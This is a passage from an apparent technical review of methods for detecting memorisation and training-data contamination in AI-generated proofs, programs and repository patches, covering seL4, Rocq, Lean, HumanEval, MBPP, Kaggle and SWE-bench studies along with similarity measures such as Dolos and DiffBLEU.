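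However, the base models were tested in an unfamiliar setting, because Isabelle computes proof states when someone runs a script and the source files do not contain them. A base model might have memorised a script from those files but be unable to reproduce it from a proof state. Fine-tuning could then have taught the model to link proof states to scripts it had already memorised. A better test would give the base models the source file up to the theorem and let them continue.

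*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* tests whether a different base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, can write whole seL4 proofs from the theorem statements. Given up to 256 attempts per theorem, it proved 1 of 105. The paper also reports asking GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, with web search disabled, for the three-step proof of the `cap_swap` theorem used in the worked example. Both failed, even after several rounds of feedback from Isabelle, and cited lemmas that do not exist. This was only one theorem, but a model that had memorised the public proof could have written it out.

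The system also did well on the three sessions excluded from fine-tuning. With Mistral-7B it proved 69.8% of their theorems, compared with 40.9% for Sledgehammer alone. Near-duplicates from the same session cannot explain this, because the fine-tuning data included nothing from these sessions. The rate was ten percentage points lower than on the validation theorems. This may be because the model had no neighbouring proofs to learn from, but He and colleagues also describe these theorems as harder. The base models may still have seen the sessions during their original training, since the proofs were public.

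The most striking example is the 29-step proof mentioned at the start of the report. The theorem concerns how seL4 handles memory faults, and the human proof is a single line that relies on several lemmas written for it. The generated proof uses none of those lemmas. It splits the problem into three similar branches and introduces intermediate conditions at four points, and the model wrote every step without help from Sledgehammer. The model clearly did not recite the human script, but He and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it is weak evidence about the other 2,166 cases.

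The base models' failure and the success on the excluded sessions together make it unlikely that recited proofs account for much of the 77.6%. The similarity scores add little to this evidence.

### Exact matches in a second seL4 study

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* also compared its system's proofs with the human ones. The system, AutoReal-Prover, is a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fine-tuned on about 200,000 seL4 proof steps with explanations, none of them from the evaluated theorems. It proved 341 of 660 theorems, and 93.55% of those proofs differed from the originals. The paper concludes from this that the model does not reproduce existing proofs.

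These proofs were short too, with 670 steps in total, or fewer than two each on average, and some steps were only the closing `done`. Each proof has about six elements if every method, lemma and definition is counted separately, and changing any one of them makes the proof "different".

The 6.45% exact-match rate rules out widespread word-for-word recitation but not widespread loose recall. Suppose a model reciting a memorised proof reproduces each of six elements independently with probability 0.95. It will then produce an exact copy about 74% of the time, so even if every match came from recitation, the model was reciting in only about 9% of cases. If the probability is 0.7 instead, recitation produces an exact copy only 12% of the time, and the same match rate would be compatible with recitation in about 55% of cases.

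For each theorem, the developers' prompt also included the definitions and lemmas that the human proof used, to test whether the model could build a proof from them. This makes matches more likely even without memorisation, so the low match rate is somewhat stronger evidence against word-for-word copying than it first appears. But the system could make up to 256 attempts at a theorem, and the paper does not explain which proof the developers compared when Isabelle accepted more than one.

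### Larger exact matches in Verdi

Bayazıt and colleagues found longer exact copies in their study of two Rocq projects. They used 187 theorems about Haskell's standard library from hs-to-coq, which translates Haskell programs into Rocq, and 579 theorems from Verdi, a framework for verifying distributed systems. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek Prover V2 each attempted every theorem once under each of four conditions.

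The conditions varied what the prompt contained. The in-file context was everything in the source file before the theorem, including complete proofs. The dependencies were definitions and theorem statements that the human proof relied on, without the proofs of those theorems. GPT-4o's success rates show how much each helped:

| Context in the prompt | hs-to-coq | Verdi |
|---|---|---|
| In-file context and dependencies | 49.2% | 30.6% |
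| In-file context only | 44.4% | 29.4% |
| Dependencies only | 39.0% | 20.2% |
| Neither | 25.7% | 6.6% |

Bayazıt and colleagues then grouped the theorems by the number of tactics in the human proof and counted how many generated proofs were identical to the human ones. In hs-to-coq, all the identical proofs were small, and Bayazıt and colleagues think these probably matched by coincidence. In Verdi, some larger proofs were also identical, which they take as a sign that the models may have memorised them.

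The study treats small matches reasonably and contains a good example of a coincidental one. For a theorem about Haskell's unit type, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, which come from different developers, both wrote `constructor; intros []; auto.` with neither kind of context in the prompt. The human proof is much longer and looks quite different, so neither model copied it, although both could have learned the idiom from the same public code.

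The apparent difference between the projects may be partly due to size. About 45 theorems in hs-to-coq have human proofs of ten or more tactics, compared with about 255 in Verdi. Even if models were equally likely to reproduce a long proof from either project, they would probably copy several times as many from Verdi and might easily copy none from hs-to-coq.

The larger Verdi matches are unlikely to be coincidental unless something in the prompt made the proof predictable, and the in-file context could have done so. If Verdi's developers often adapted one lemma's proof to prove the next, a model that did the same with a neighbouring proof in the prompt could reproduce the reference exactly. In-file context also helped most models with Verdi's longer proofs. For theorems with 20 to 24 tactics, adding it to the dependencies raised GPT-4o's success rate by 22 percentage points.

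But the same context could also help a model recall the proof. A model trained on the source file would have seen the same text before the proof. Showing it again is a form of partial-prompt completion, so better results with in-file context are compatible with both explanations.

Bayazıt and colleagues do not report the number of identical proofs for each condition, which would help. A long exact match with no in-file context would point to memorisation, because the prompt would contain no earlier proof from the file to adapt. If long matches occurred only with in-file context, the model could have either memorised the proof or adapted an earlier one. The evaluator could then keep the file but delete the earlier proofs, leaving the theorem statements as a cue. Comparing each match with the prompt, as recommended earlier, would be simpler.

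*Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* replaced theorems whose prompts contained other reference proofs, which was practical for a sample of 100. But Bayazıt and colleagues tested every theorem in both projects, so nearly every prompt with in-file context contained other reference proofs.

### Low overlap without a point of comparison

The memorisation check in the Lean benchmark *FormalTCS* is closer to the completion tests described earlier than to a comparison of finished proofs. The benchmark contains 143 results from papers accepted at four theoretical computer science conferences in 2025 and 2026. Its developers tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had memorised the papers by giving the models the beginning of a theorem, the beginning of a proof, or an anonymous description of a result. They removed titles, authors, citations and theorem numbers, and turned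 off retrieval. The average ROUGE-L score on this test was below 9.6%, as mentioned earlier.

*FormalTCS* presents this as evidence of relatively low risk and states that it does not prove the models never saw the papers. That caution is justified, because an average this low could still include some recitation. Suppose the withheld proof has 2,000 tokens and the model recites the first 100 perfectly before stopping. Its ROUGE-L score, calculated as F1, is 200/2,100, or 9.5%. Removing identifying details also removes cues that might have helped a model recall the text. Running the same test on older, widely copied papers would help show whether it can detect memorisation at all.

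The check covers the papers' prose but not the benchmark's Lean proofs. Checking the proofs would raise another problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models the benchmark evaluates, helped write them. Experts needed to make substantive changes to only 15% of these proofs. If GPT-5.6 Sol's later proofs resembled the references, this might be because the same model had written both.

Unclear authorship also affects *SeVerus* (2026), a benchmark for verifying Rust programs. Its developers could not rule out that AI agents had helped to write the original solutions, though they believe that people revised most of them. They removed lemmas from finished projects and had agents restore the missing work. As they removed more, the agents' lemmas and the structure of their solutions became less similar to the originals, so the developers infer that the harder levels are less exposed to contamination.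 But similarity would probably fall whether or not the agents had memorised the originals, because an agent replacing many lemmas has more freedom to reorganise the argument than one fitting a single lemma into existing proofs.

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) reports very low overlap between model and human proofs in Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Across 830 tasks, the proof lines that Claude Sonnet 4.5 added had a median Jaccard similarity of 6.5% to those that human experts added. The score is low partly because the model's proofs were longer. On the tasks it solved, the model added a median of 24 lines, compared with 9 for the humans. If a 24-line proof contained all 9 lines of the human one, with no repeated lines, the Jaccard similarity would be only 9/24, or 37.5%. At these lengths, a score of 6.5% means that the two proofs share about two lines, or 22% of the human proof. That percentage,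 called containment, is still low, but it better indicates how much of the reference the model reproduced. The model failed at least 142 of the 830 tasks, so the 6.5% median covers failed proofs as well as passing ones.

### The same argument in different words

All these comparisons could miss a model that recalled an argument but wrote it differently. Nikolaou measured how different two versions of the same argument can look, using 19 Lean proofs of three theorems: that there are infinitely many primes, that the square root of two is irrational, and the formula for the sum of the first *n* whole numbers. For each theorem, Nikolaou chose one proof as a base and labelled the others by how closely their arguments resembled it. For example, one version of Euclid's proof about primes just moves the main step into a separate lemma.

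The table gives the average similarity to the base proof. Edit similarity is on tokens, and the other two measures are Jaccard similarities.

| Measure | Same argument | Similar argument | Different argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity of the source text | 0.266 | 0.168 | 0.186 |
| Library theorems used directly | 0.982 | 0.271 | 0.123 |
| All direct and indirect dependencies | 1.000 | 0.656 | 0.447 |

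Rewritten versions of the same argument had an average edit similarity of only 0.266, and proofs with different arguments scored slightly higher than proofs with similar arguments. Low edit similarity therefore cannot rule out that a model recalled the argument. The 0.266 average comes from three pairs, one for each theorem, and the labels are Nikolaou's own judgement, so it does not show how often such rewriting happens in practice.

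Comparing the facts that two proofs depend on worked much better. A model that rearranges a memorised proof will probably still need most of the same library theorems. This measure also needs a baseline, because even proofs with different arguments shared 45% of their dependencies, many of them basic definitions. The comparison would be less informative for AutoReal-Prover, whose prompts already listed the lemmas from the human proof.

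Comparing dependencies can mislead when one proof cites a library result that contains most of the argument. One of Nikolaou's proofs about primes cites a version of Euclid's argument from Lean's mathematical library. Its dependencies had a similarity of 0.66 to those of the written-out Euclidean proof, lower than the 0.88 for a different proof based on Fermat numbers. A model could therefore avoid detection by replacing a memorised argument with a citation.

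### Testing on theorems without published proofs

Tu and colleagues tested AutoRocq on new lemmas without a similarity check. They argued that leakage was a minimal risk because the lemmas had no published proofs. They did not know whether a lemma was provable until a system proved it.

This is a strong argument against word-for-word recall, since no proof existed for the model to recite. The model could still adapt a memorised proof of a similar lemma, but without reference solutions, its outputs cannot be checked for similarity. The new lemmas also do not show how much of AutoRocq's score on the public proofs in CoqGym came from leakage.

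The fall in success rate between CoqGym and the new lemmas also depends on how a system builds its proofs. The competing systems Copra and PALM used GPT-4.1, as AutoRocq did, so all three had access to the same memorised proofs. Copra, which builds proofs step by step, proved more than 500 of the 1,717 CoqGym lemmas (at least 29%) and about 28% of the new ones. PALM also proved more than 500 of the CoqGym lemmas but only about 10% of the new ones.

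PALM asks the model for a complete proof and then repairs it, which gives the model a better chance to recite a memorised proof. Recitation on CoqGym would explain PALM's much larger fall. Tu and colleagues instead attribute the fall to whole-proof generation handling complex lemmas poorly, which would also explain it. Comparing PALM's accepted CoqGym proofs, as the model wrote them before any repairs, with the published ones would help to separate these explanations.

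## Extending the test to functions and whole programs

A model that copies a formal proof has to keep the names of the library lemmas, or the proof assistant will reject the proof. Programmers, however, choose most of the names in their programs. A copied function will still pass its tests if someone renames every variable or runs a formatter on the code.

Programs also leave more room for different solutions, because the tests check only results. One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, asks for the sum of *n* + (*n* − 2) + (*n* − 4) and so on, down to the last positive term. The reference solution, which Riddell and colleagues reproduce, is recursive. It gives 0 when *n* is below 1, and otherwise adds *n* to its own result for *n* − 2. The two functions below give the same answer for every non-negative whole number:

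```
def sum_series(n):
    return sum(range(n, 0, -2))

def sum_series(n):
    return (n + 1) ** 2 // 4
```

The three solutions have almost nothing in common apart from the first line. A close match on such a task is therefore fairly strong evidence of memorisation, provided the measure still detects a copy with different names or formatting.

### How Dolos compares programs

The plagiarism detector Dolos handles renaming and reformatting by comparing syntax. A team at Ghent University built it to find copying among students' programming assignments. Maertens, Van Neyghem and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos*, describe how it works:

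1. **Parse.** A parser turns each file into a syntax tree, which records, for example, that a line is an assignment with a name on the left and a number on the right. Spacing and line breaks no longer matter.
2. **Mask.** Dolos hides the names, the contents of strings and the comments, and writes out the tree as a sequence of syntax tokens.
3. **Hash.** It converts every run of *k* consecutive tokens into a whole number, called a hash. Identical runs always get the same number.
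4. **Select.** It slides a window over the hashes, *w* at a time, and keeps the lowest in each window. The hashes it keeps are the file's *fingerprints*, and this way of choosing them is called winnowing.
5. **Compare.** It looks for fingerprints that two files share. Matching stretches count wherever they occur, so moving a block of code elsewhere in the file hardly affects the score.

A small example shows the effect of renaming. The second function is a copy of the first with every name changed:

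```
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s += p
    return s

def add_up(values):
    result = 0
    for v in values:
        result += v
    return result
```

Without punctuation, each function has 15 tokens. Eight of them are names, and all eight differ, so the edit similarity on tokens is only 7/15, or 0.467. After parsing and masking, both functions become the same sequence, which in simplified form is:

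```
function name parameters name assign name number
loop name name update name name return name
```

With *k* = 3, this sequence has 13 runs. Suppose their hashes, in order, are 62, 17, 85, 40, 23, 91, 54, 12, 78, 35, 69, 29 and 47. With windows of four, the first window contains 62, 17, 85 and 40, so Dolos keeps 17. The second window also gives 17, and the third gives 23. After all ten windows, the fingerprints are 17, 23, 12 and 29. The renamed copy has the same four, so its similarity to the original is 1.

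Now suppose the copy ends with `return round(result)`. This changes the last run and adds three more. If the last four hashes are 58, 33, 74 and 20, Dolos keeps 20 as a fifth fingerprint. The two functions then share four of five fingerprints, a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, and the copy still contains all four fingerprints from the original.

Winnowing saves memory but misses some short matches. If two files share at least *w* + *k* − 1 consecutive tokens (six in the example), they contain an identical window and must have a fingerprint in common. A shorter shared run may not produce a common fingerprint, and a run of fewer than *k* tokens never does.

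Masking also makes some unrelated functions look the same. A function that starts from 1 and multiplies the values together (`result *= v`) would produce the same simplified sequence as the two above. Riddell and colleagues list a real example, a perfect match between a function that returns the last digit of a number, `n % 10`, and one that shifts a number's binary digits, `b << 1`. Running both functions would distinguish them, as in the 2026 work on functional memorisation described earlier.

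Evaluators of language models should not rely on the similarity threshold that Dolos suggests. The tool measures each file's similarity to its nearest neighbour and assumes that the scores form two humps, with independent solutions in the lower half of the scale and copies near the top. It sets the threshold where it estimates that the humps cross. Maertens and colleagues explain that this method assumes all the files solve the same assignment. A benchmark usually has one reference solution and a few outputs per task, which is too few to form two humps. On a one-line task, independent solutions would also score near the top.

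### Searching training data for benchmark solutions

In 2024, Riddell and colleagues used Dolos and edit similarity together to measure contamination in two popular benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They searched two public training collections for the reference solutions to all 164 HumanEval tasks and the 500 MBPP test tasks. The search covered 95 GiB of GitHub code in the Pile and 60 GB of Python in the Stack.

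Riddell and colleagues searched in two stages because they estimated that an exhaustive search of the Stack's Python files for the MBPP solutions alone would take 520,000 processor-hours. They first slid a window as long as the reference solution through the training files, one character at a time, and scored each position by edit similarity. Then they ran Dolos on the 500 best matches for each task and kept the higher of the two scores for each match.

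The table shows the share of tasks whose best match reached each score.

| Best match | MBPP in the Pile | MBPP in the Stack | HumanEval in the Pile | HumanEval in the Stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 20.8% | 12.2% | 18.9% |
| Above 90 | 6.9% | 32.2% | 15.9% | 39.6% |
| Above 80 | 11.4% | 50.8% | 29.9% | 63.4% |

The Stack's developers had already tried to remove both benchmarks by matching strings, so these are the matches that remained afterwards.

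Riddell and colleagues treat a score of 100 as proof that a solution was in the training data. They call their counts minimums because they searched for only one solution per task and in only part of each collection. The first stage could also miss a heavily renamed copy, since Dolos examined only the best 500 matches. But false matches inflate the counts. For 17 MBPP tasks, the Stack contained ten or more perfect matches, and the paper prints one for each. At least three of these do something different from the reference solution, including one that counts nines in a list where the reference counts positive numbers. Others match only because the code is so short, such as `return min(xs)`. The true rate of contamination could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in the table.

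Riddell and colleagues then compared the matches with the accuracy of three families of models. StarCoderBase had trained on the Stack, and Pythia and CodeGen-NL on the Pile. For each benchmark, they ranked the tasks by the average score of the ten closest matches, and compared the top tenth with the bottom tenth. These are the results for the largest model in each family:

| Model | MBPP, closest matches | MBPP, most distant | HumanEval, closest matches | HumanEval, most distant |
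|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | 72.0% | 22.0% | 75.0% | 31.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 40.0% | 8.0% | 56.3% | 0% |
| CodeGen-NL-16B | 48.0% | 6.0% | 62.5% | 0% |

The differences are large, though a tenth of HumanEval is only 16 tasks. StarCoderBase's 75.0% and 31.3% represent 12 tasks and 5.

Removing every task with a match scoring above 80 reduced StarCoderBase's accuracy on MBPP from 41.6% to 29.7% and Pythia's from 17.8% to 15.8%. The gap between them fell from 23.8 to 13.9 percentage points. Riddell and colleagues conclude that contamination may account for much of the difference between models. However, they chose which tasks to remove for each model based on its own training data, which left about 246 tasks for StarCoderBase and 443 for Pythia. Part of the drop in the gap may come from comparing the models on different tasks.

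### Whether the matched tasks were easier

A simple function is easy to write and likely to appear in many public files. Models could therefore do better on tasks with close matches even if they had memorised nothing.

To test this, Riddell and colleagues checked how well a model that had not trained on the Stack did on the tasks with perfect matches in it. If those tasks were easier, this model should also do better on them than on the others.

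| Model | MBPP, match in the Stack | MBPP, no match | HumanEval, match in the Stack | HumanEval, no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15.5B (trained on the Stack) | 71.2% | 33.8% | 64.5% | 22.6% |
| CodeGen-NL-16B (trained on the Pile) | 11.5% | 21.7% | 48.4% | 6.8% |

The result on MBPP is convincing. StarCoderBase solved the 104 matched tasks at more than twice the rate of the other tasks, even though the matched tasks were harder for CodeGen-NL. Only two of the 104 also had a perfect match in the Pile, so CodeGen-NL is a nearly clean control. Exposure to the solutions therefore explains StarCoderBase's advantage on the matched tasks more easily than difficulty does.

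On HumanEval, both models did about 42 percentage points better on the matched tasks, as one would expect if those tasks were easier. The control is less reliable here because 16 of the 31 matched tasks also had a perfect match in the Pile, so CodeGen-NL might have memorised those 16.

The published figures help a little to separate the two explanations. CodeGen-NL solved 15 of the 31 tasks with a match in the Stack, and 12 of the 20 with a match in the Pile. At most 12 of those 15 solved tasks can have matched both collections, so at least three came from the 15 tasks that matched only the Stack, a success rate of at least 20%. The rate was at most 7% among the 129 tasks that matched neither collection. The tasks that matched only the Stack were thus probably easier for CodeGen-NL too, although three tasks are a small sample. For MBPP, but not for HumanEval, the evidence supports Riddell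 and colleagues' conclusion that the link between matches and accuracy does not depend on difficulty.

A plot of each MBPP solution's length against the similarity score of its best match shows no relationship. This makes it less likely that length explains the overall result, but short matches are still not trustworthy. All three of the MBPP tasks with ten or more perfect matches in the Pile have one-line solutions.

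The study also includes a clear case where contamination did not lead to a correct answer. The recursive `sum_series` function appears word for word, under the same name, in the Stack, which was part of the training data, and the task had at least ten perfect matches. StarCoderBase still wrote a loop that adds up all the numbers below *n*, which is wrong and has little similarity to the reference.

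### A check on a model's own fine-tuning data

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) applied the first half of this method to their own training data. They fine-tuned open models to choose the better of two pieces of code, using about 62,000 examples that a language model had produced from real code changes and from reviews of other models' code. They evaluated the fine-tuned models on 1,364 pairs, and used edit similarity to find the closest match in the training data for each piece of code in those pairs.

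Between 0.1% and 1.7% of the preferred pieces had a match above 80 among the preferred pieces in the training data. Liu and colleagues describe the data as almost free of contamination. They contrast this with Riddell and colleagues' figures of 50.8% and 63.4%, which they misreport as shares of the code in the Stack. Those figures are shares of the tasks in MBPP and HumanEval.

The two sets of figures also measure different things. Riddell and colleagues kept the higher of two scores, one of them from Dolos. Liu and colleagues did not use Dolos, so they would have missed many copies with renamed identifiers. Two functions can also score 80 without copying, because they have the same structure. In Liu and colleagues' example, both functions have the same five-line structure, but one tests whether a word has an even number of letters and the other tests whether a dictionary is empty.

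A larger limitation is that the check covers only the fine-tuning data. The evaluation includes 660 pairs in which the correct program is a human-written solution from extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned open models that could have learned those solutions in their original training, and a search of the fine-tuning examples would not reveal this.

### An agent's programs and public Kaggle solutions

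Comparing whole programs is also difficult because the two texts may differ greatly in size. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) faced this problem in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, when they tested a machine-learning agent called Malena. Malena is a language model that works in one long coding session with a few tools. It has up to 24 hours to write programs, train models and submit predictions for a Kaggle competition. Using GLM 5.2, it did well enough for a medal on 62.5% of 30 competitions. All 30 were public, so the model might have memorised published solutions.

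Brilliantov and colleagues collected 1,350 human solutions to the 30 competitions and compared them with Malena's programs using Dolos. Malena's files were usually much smaller than the human ones, so the researchers replaced the tool's default score, a form of Jaccard similarity, with containment, the share of the smaller file's tokens that also appear in the other file. They also recorded the longest run the two files shared.

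As a baseline, they compared human solutions with one another, using only pairs with different labels. They describe these solutions as distinct and independently written. Both comparisons pooled all 30 competitions, so most pairs were solutions to different problems.

| Containment | Pairs | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 473,850 | 0.008 | 0.077 | 0.143 | 0.453 |
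| Malena and human | 924,750 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.020 |

None of the 924,750 pairs exceeded the baseline's 95th percentile on both containment and longest shared run, which a pair had to do to count as suspicious.

The percentiles alone are weak evidence about copying within one competition. In a second check, the same paper reports 62,207 same-competition pairs for Malena (6.7% of its total) and 33,465 for the human baseline (7.1%). Since only 1% of all Malena's pairs exceed 0.020, at least 85% of its same-competition pairs must be at or below that value, which is a very low similarity. But the remaining 1% is about 9,250 pairs. The total corresponds to 685 saved versions of Malena's programs, so that is more than 13 pairs per version. A program needs only one source to be a copy, so all 685 could be copies without changing any percentile in the table.

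The rule for suspicious pairs is better evidence because it covers every pair. Pooling the competitions makes its containment threshold stricter, since solutions to the same problem are likely to share more code than solutions to different ones. A baseline restricted to one competition would probably have a 95th percentile above 0.143. If Malena had reproduced half of a public solution in one unbroken block, the rule would almost certainly have flagged it. The check is therefore good evidence against extensive near-verbatim copying from the solutions in the collection.

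A negative result is much weaker evidence against copying on a smaller scale. Suppose Malena reproduced a 40-line data preparation routine in a 500-line program. If the lines are of similar length, containment is about 0.08, well below the threshold, yet those 40 lines could contain the idea that won the competition. Because a program must exceed both thresholds, the test could also miss one that reproduced several short routines with new code between them, since it could have high containment but no long shared run. The human files are also larger and therefore more likely to share a long run by chance, so the second threshold may be too high for Malena's smaller files.

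The human baseline may also be too high, because Kaggle competitors can reuse one another's public solutions, and competitors with different labels may not have worked separately. Similarity jumps from 0.143 at the 95th percentile to 0.453 at the 99th, which shows that some pairs share a great deal of code.

Malena's scores are so far below the human ones that the two groups probably write differently. That difference could hide memorisation. If a model reproduced a memorised winning approach in its own style, Dolos might miss the connection, as JPlag often did in the rewriting experiment described earlier.

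Brilliantov and colleagues also compared only solutions to the same competition. They used a language model to turn sections of each program into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the sections have similar content. One measure averaged each program's embeddings before comparing them. On this measure, the median similarity was 0.773 between Malena and human solutions and 0.735 between human solutions. At the 99th percentile, Malena's similarity to human solutions was the lower of the two, at 0.919 compared with 0.968 between human solutions. Malena had no unusually high scores, which again counts against wholesale copying. But if some people copied from one another, their solutions would produce the highest human scores, and a model could score below those while still reusing a lot of human code.

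A stricter version of the Dolos check would compare solutions to one competition at a time, exclude human solutions known to derive from one another, and flag any pair that is unusual on either measure. It would also report the highest score for each of Malena's programs, since an average over hundreds of unrelated solutions can hide a close match to one source.

Brilliantov and colleagues also argue that if the model had memorised complete solutions, it should do almost as well when it writes a program in a single reply as when it can explore the data and run code. It did much worse in a single reply. This is reasonable evidence that the model could not recite finished programs that worked, but a model that remembered only the winning method would also need to inspect the files and fix errors to get a good result.

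## Extending the test to repository patches

In most benchmarks of repository repair, the reference solution is the patch that the project's own developers merged, and anyone can read it online. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. Raghavendra and colleagues report that OpenAI stopped publishing results on it because of concerns about contamination. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had screened SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks for signs of memorisation and left the flagged problems out of its headline figures. OpenAI was also concerned about the quality of the tests. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed and attributed 59.4% of the failures to flawed tests.

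### How patches differ from complete programs

A similarity measure that ignores plus and minus signs can score two patches as identical when they do opposite things. For example, one patch might delete the line `free(buf);` because a program releases the same memory twice, while another adds that line because a program never releases the memory. An evaluator can distinguish such patches by counting an added token and a removed token as different tokens.

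The unchanged lines around each change can also dominate the score. This invented reference patch stops a C function from reading outside an array:

```
 int tile_id(Image *img, int i) {
     int n = img->count;
     Tile *t = img->tiles;
+    if (i < 0 || i >= n) return -1;
     log_access(img, i);
     return t[i].id;
 }
```

Suppose a model instead forces the index into the valid range by adding `i = clamp(i, 0, n - 1);` at the same place. Six of the seven lines in each patch are the same, so the edit similarity is 0.857 on all lines, but it is 0 on added lines alone.

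The repository also leaves fewer choices than an empty file does. In the example, the variables already have names, and if neighbouring functions return −1 on error, a new check will probably do the same. Sometimes the bug report suggests the fix. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 SWE-bench Verified bugs that ten leading systems had all fixed, although the models had probably not trained on the fixes. For 21 of these bugs, the report contained hints about the solution. In one case, the reporter asked for the web framework Flask to raise a `ValueError` when a component had an empty name, and the developers' patch does that.

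### Average overlap in SWE Atlas

Raghavendra and colleagues compared passing patches with the reference patches on two kinds of task, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and writing tests. The models worked through Claude Code and Codex, agent programs from Anthropic and OpenAI that let a model read files, run commands and edit code. These are the average scores:

| Task | Model | Jaccard, added lines | `difflib` ratio, whole patch |
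|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Refactoring | GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Test writing | Opus 4.7 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Test writing | GPT-5.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

They reason that a model reciting the reference patches would produce a cluster of scores near 1.0, and conclude that the distribution they observed is inconsistent with verbatim memorisation. But they publish only averages, which cannot rule out such a cluster. Suppose Opus 4.6 copied a share *x* of its passing refactoring patches exactly, and the others averaged 0.35, as GPT-5.4's did. Then:

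```
x + 0.35 × (1 − x) = 0.51,  so x ≈ 0.25
```

The same calculation with the `difflib` averages gives 0.18. Opus 4.6 passed about 75 of its 210 refactoring attempts, so either average is consistent with more than a dozen exact copies. There is no sign that Opus 4.6 copied solutions, but a histogram of the scores would show whether it did.

Raghavendra and colleagues also describe the refactoring patches as sharing roughly a third to a half of their added lines with the reference. The real share is probably higher, because Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared lines by the size of the two patches' union. If two patches each add 100 distinct lines and share 68, their union has 132 lines and their Jaccard similarity is 0.515. For patches of equal size, a score of 0.51 therefore means that they share about two-thirds of their lines, and a score of 0.35 means that they share about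 half.

This overlap can arise without memorisation. Some of the refactoring tasks ask the agent to move code to a more suitable file. The moved lines count as added lines, but the agent copies them from the repository, and almost any correct patch will contain them. These were also the easiest refactoring tasks. The four leading agents passed between 57% and 67% of them, so these tasks make up a larger share of the passing patches than of the benchmark. Independently written tests would overlap much less, because whoever writes them has to invent names, example data and checks.

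Raghavendra and colleagues could have obtained a rough baseline from the same data by comparing the two models' patches with each other on the refactoring tasks that both passed.

### CodeBLEU and DiffBLEU

In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a similarity measure for patches. They were studying agents that repair security vulnerabilities, using SEC-bench, a benchmark of 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. GPT-5.6 Sol, working through Codex, passed 97.3% of the tasks, and Shen and colleagues wanted to know whether it was reproducing the developers' patches.

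In one patch, for the image library OpenEXR, the agent added the same boundary check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. But it also added a comment, worded the error message differently and changed a loop limit elsewhere, so an ordinary token comparison would understate how similar the patches are and could miss the match.

The new measure, DiffBLEU, is based on an existing one for generated code called CodeBLEU. For a reference *r* and a candidate *c*, CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four scores:

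```
CodeBLEU = α × BLEU(r, c) + β × BLEUw(r, c)
         + γ × AST(r, c)  + δ × DF(r, c)
```

- `BLEU` measures how many of the candidate's short runs of tokens also appear in the reference.
- `BLEUw` does the same but gives more weight to keywords of the programming language, such as `if` and `return`.
- `AST` is the share of the candidate's syntax subtrees that match subtrees in the reference.
- `DF` is the share of the candidate's data-flow links that match. A data-flow link records that one value in the program depends on another.

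DiffBLEU applies the first two scores to the patches themselves, written Δ, and the other two to the code around them, written *C*:

```
DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU(Δr, Δc) + 0.3 × BLEUw(Δr, Δc)
         + 0.2 × AST(Cr, Cc)  + 0.2 × DF(Cr, Cc)
```

Before comparing the patches, DiffBLEU removes comments, replaces literal values such as error messages with placeholders, and separates added tokens from removed ones. It includes surrounding code only if that code controls the changed lines or exchanges data with them, because the unchanged code in a whole function could outweigh the changes.

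Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75. The two context scores contribute at most 0.4, so matching context alone cannot bring a patch above the threshold. But two patches to the same lines will share much of their context whatever they change. If both context scores are 0.9, they contribute 0.36, and the two patch scores need to average only just over 0.65.

To set the threshold, Shen and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2.6, write patches for 100 vulnerabilities from ARVO, a larger collection. Three security researchers judged whether each patch was substantially similar to the developers' patch in its control flow, its use of variables and statements, and its error handling. Shen and colleagues chose the threshold that best fitted the majority judgements. They then checked it on patches for 100 other vulnerabilities, written and judged in the same way.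 The threshold gave no false positives, and the researchers had judged only 1.1% of the patches below it to be similar.

The check offers limited reassurance because few patches scored above the threshold. If all 100 tasks produced a patch, 1.1% must mean one patch out of somewhere between 87 and 95, which leaves only 5 to 13 above the threshold. Even if one flag in five were wrong, a sample that small could contain no errors. Another weakness, shared by any threshold based on human labels, is that the labels record how similar two patches are but not why.

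### Why agents' patches scored higher

Shen and colleagues tested three models on SEC-bench, first alone and then as agents. Working alone, a model received the code that the developers' patch had changed, such as the whole function around it, and could not run anything. As an agent, it had the full repository, an input that triggered the crash, and commands for building and checking the program. The table shows the share of patches above 0.75:

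| Model and agent program | Model alone | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash with OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that agents help a model recall memorised patches by giving it better context. This is plausible, since the original surrounding text can prompt recall, as it does in partial-prompt completion. But the same context also helps a model work out the right fix. An agent can follow a variable through the repository, see how similar functions handle errors, and discard an attempt that does not stop the crash.

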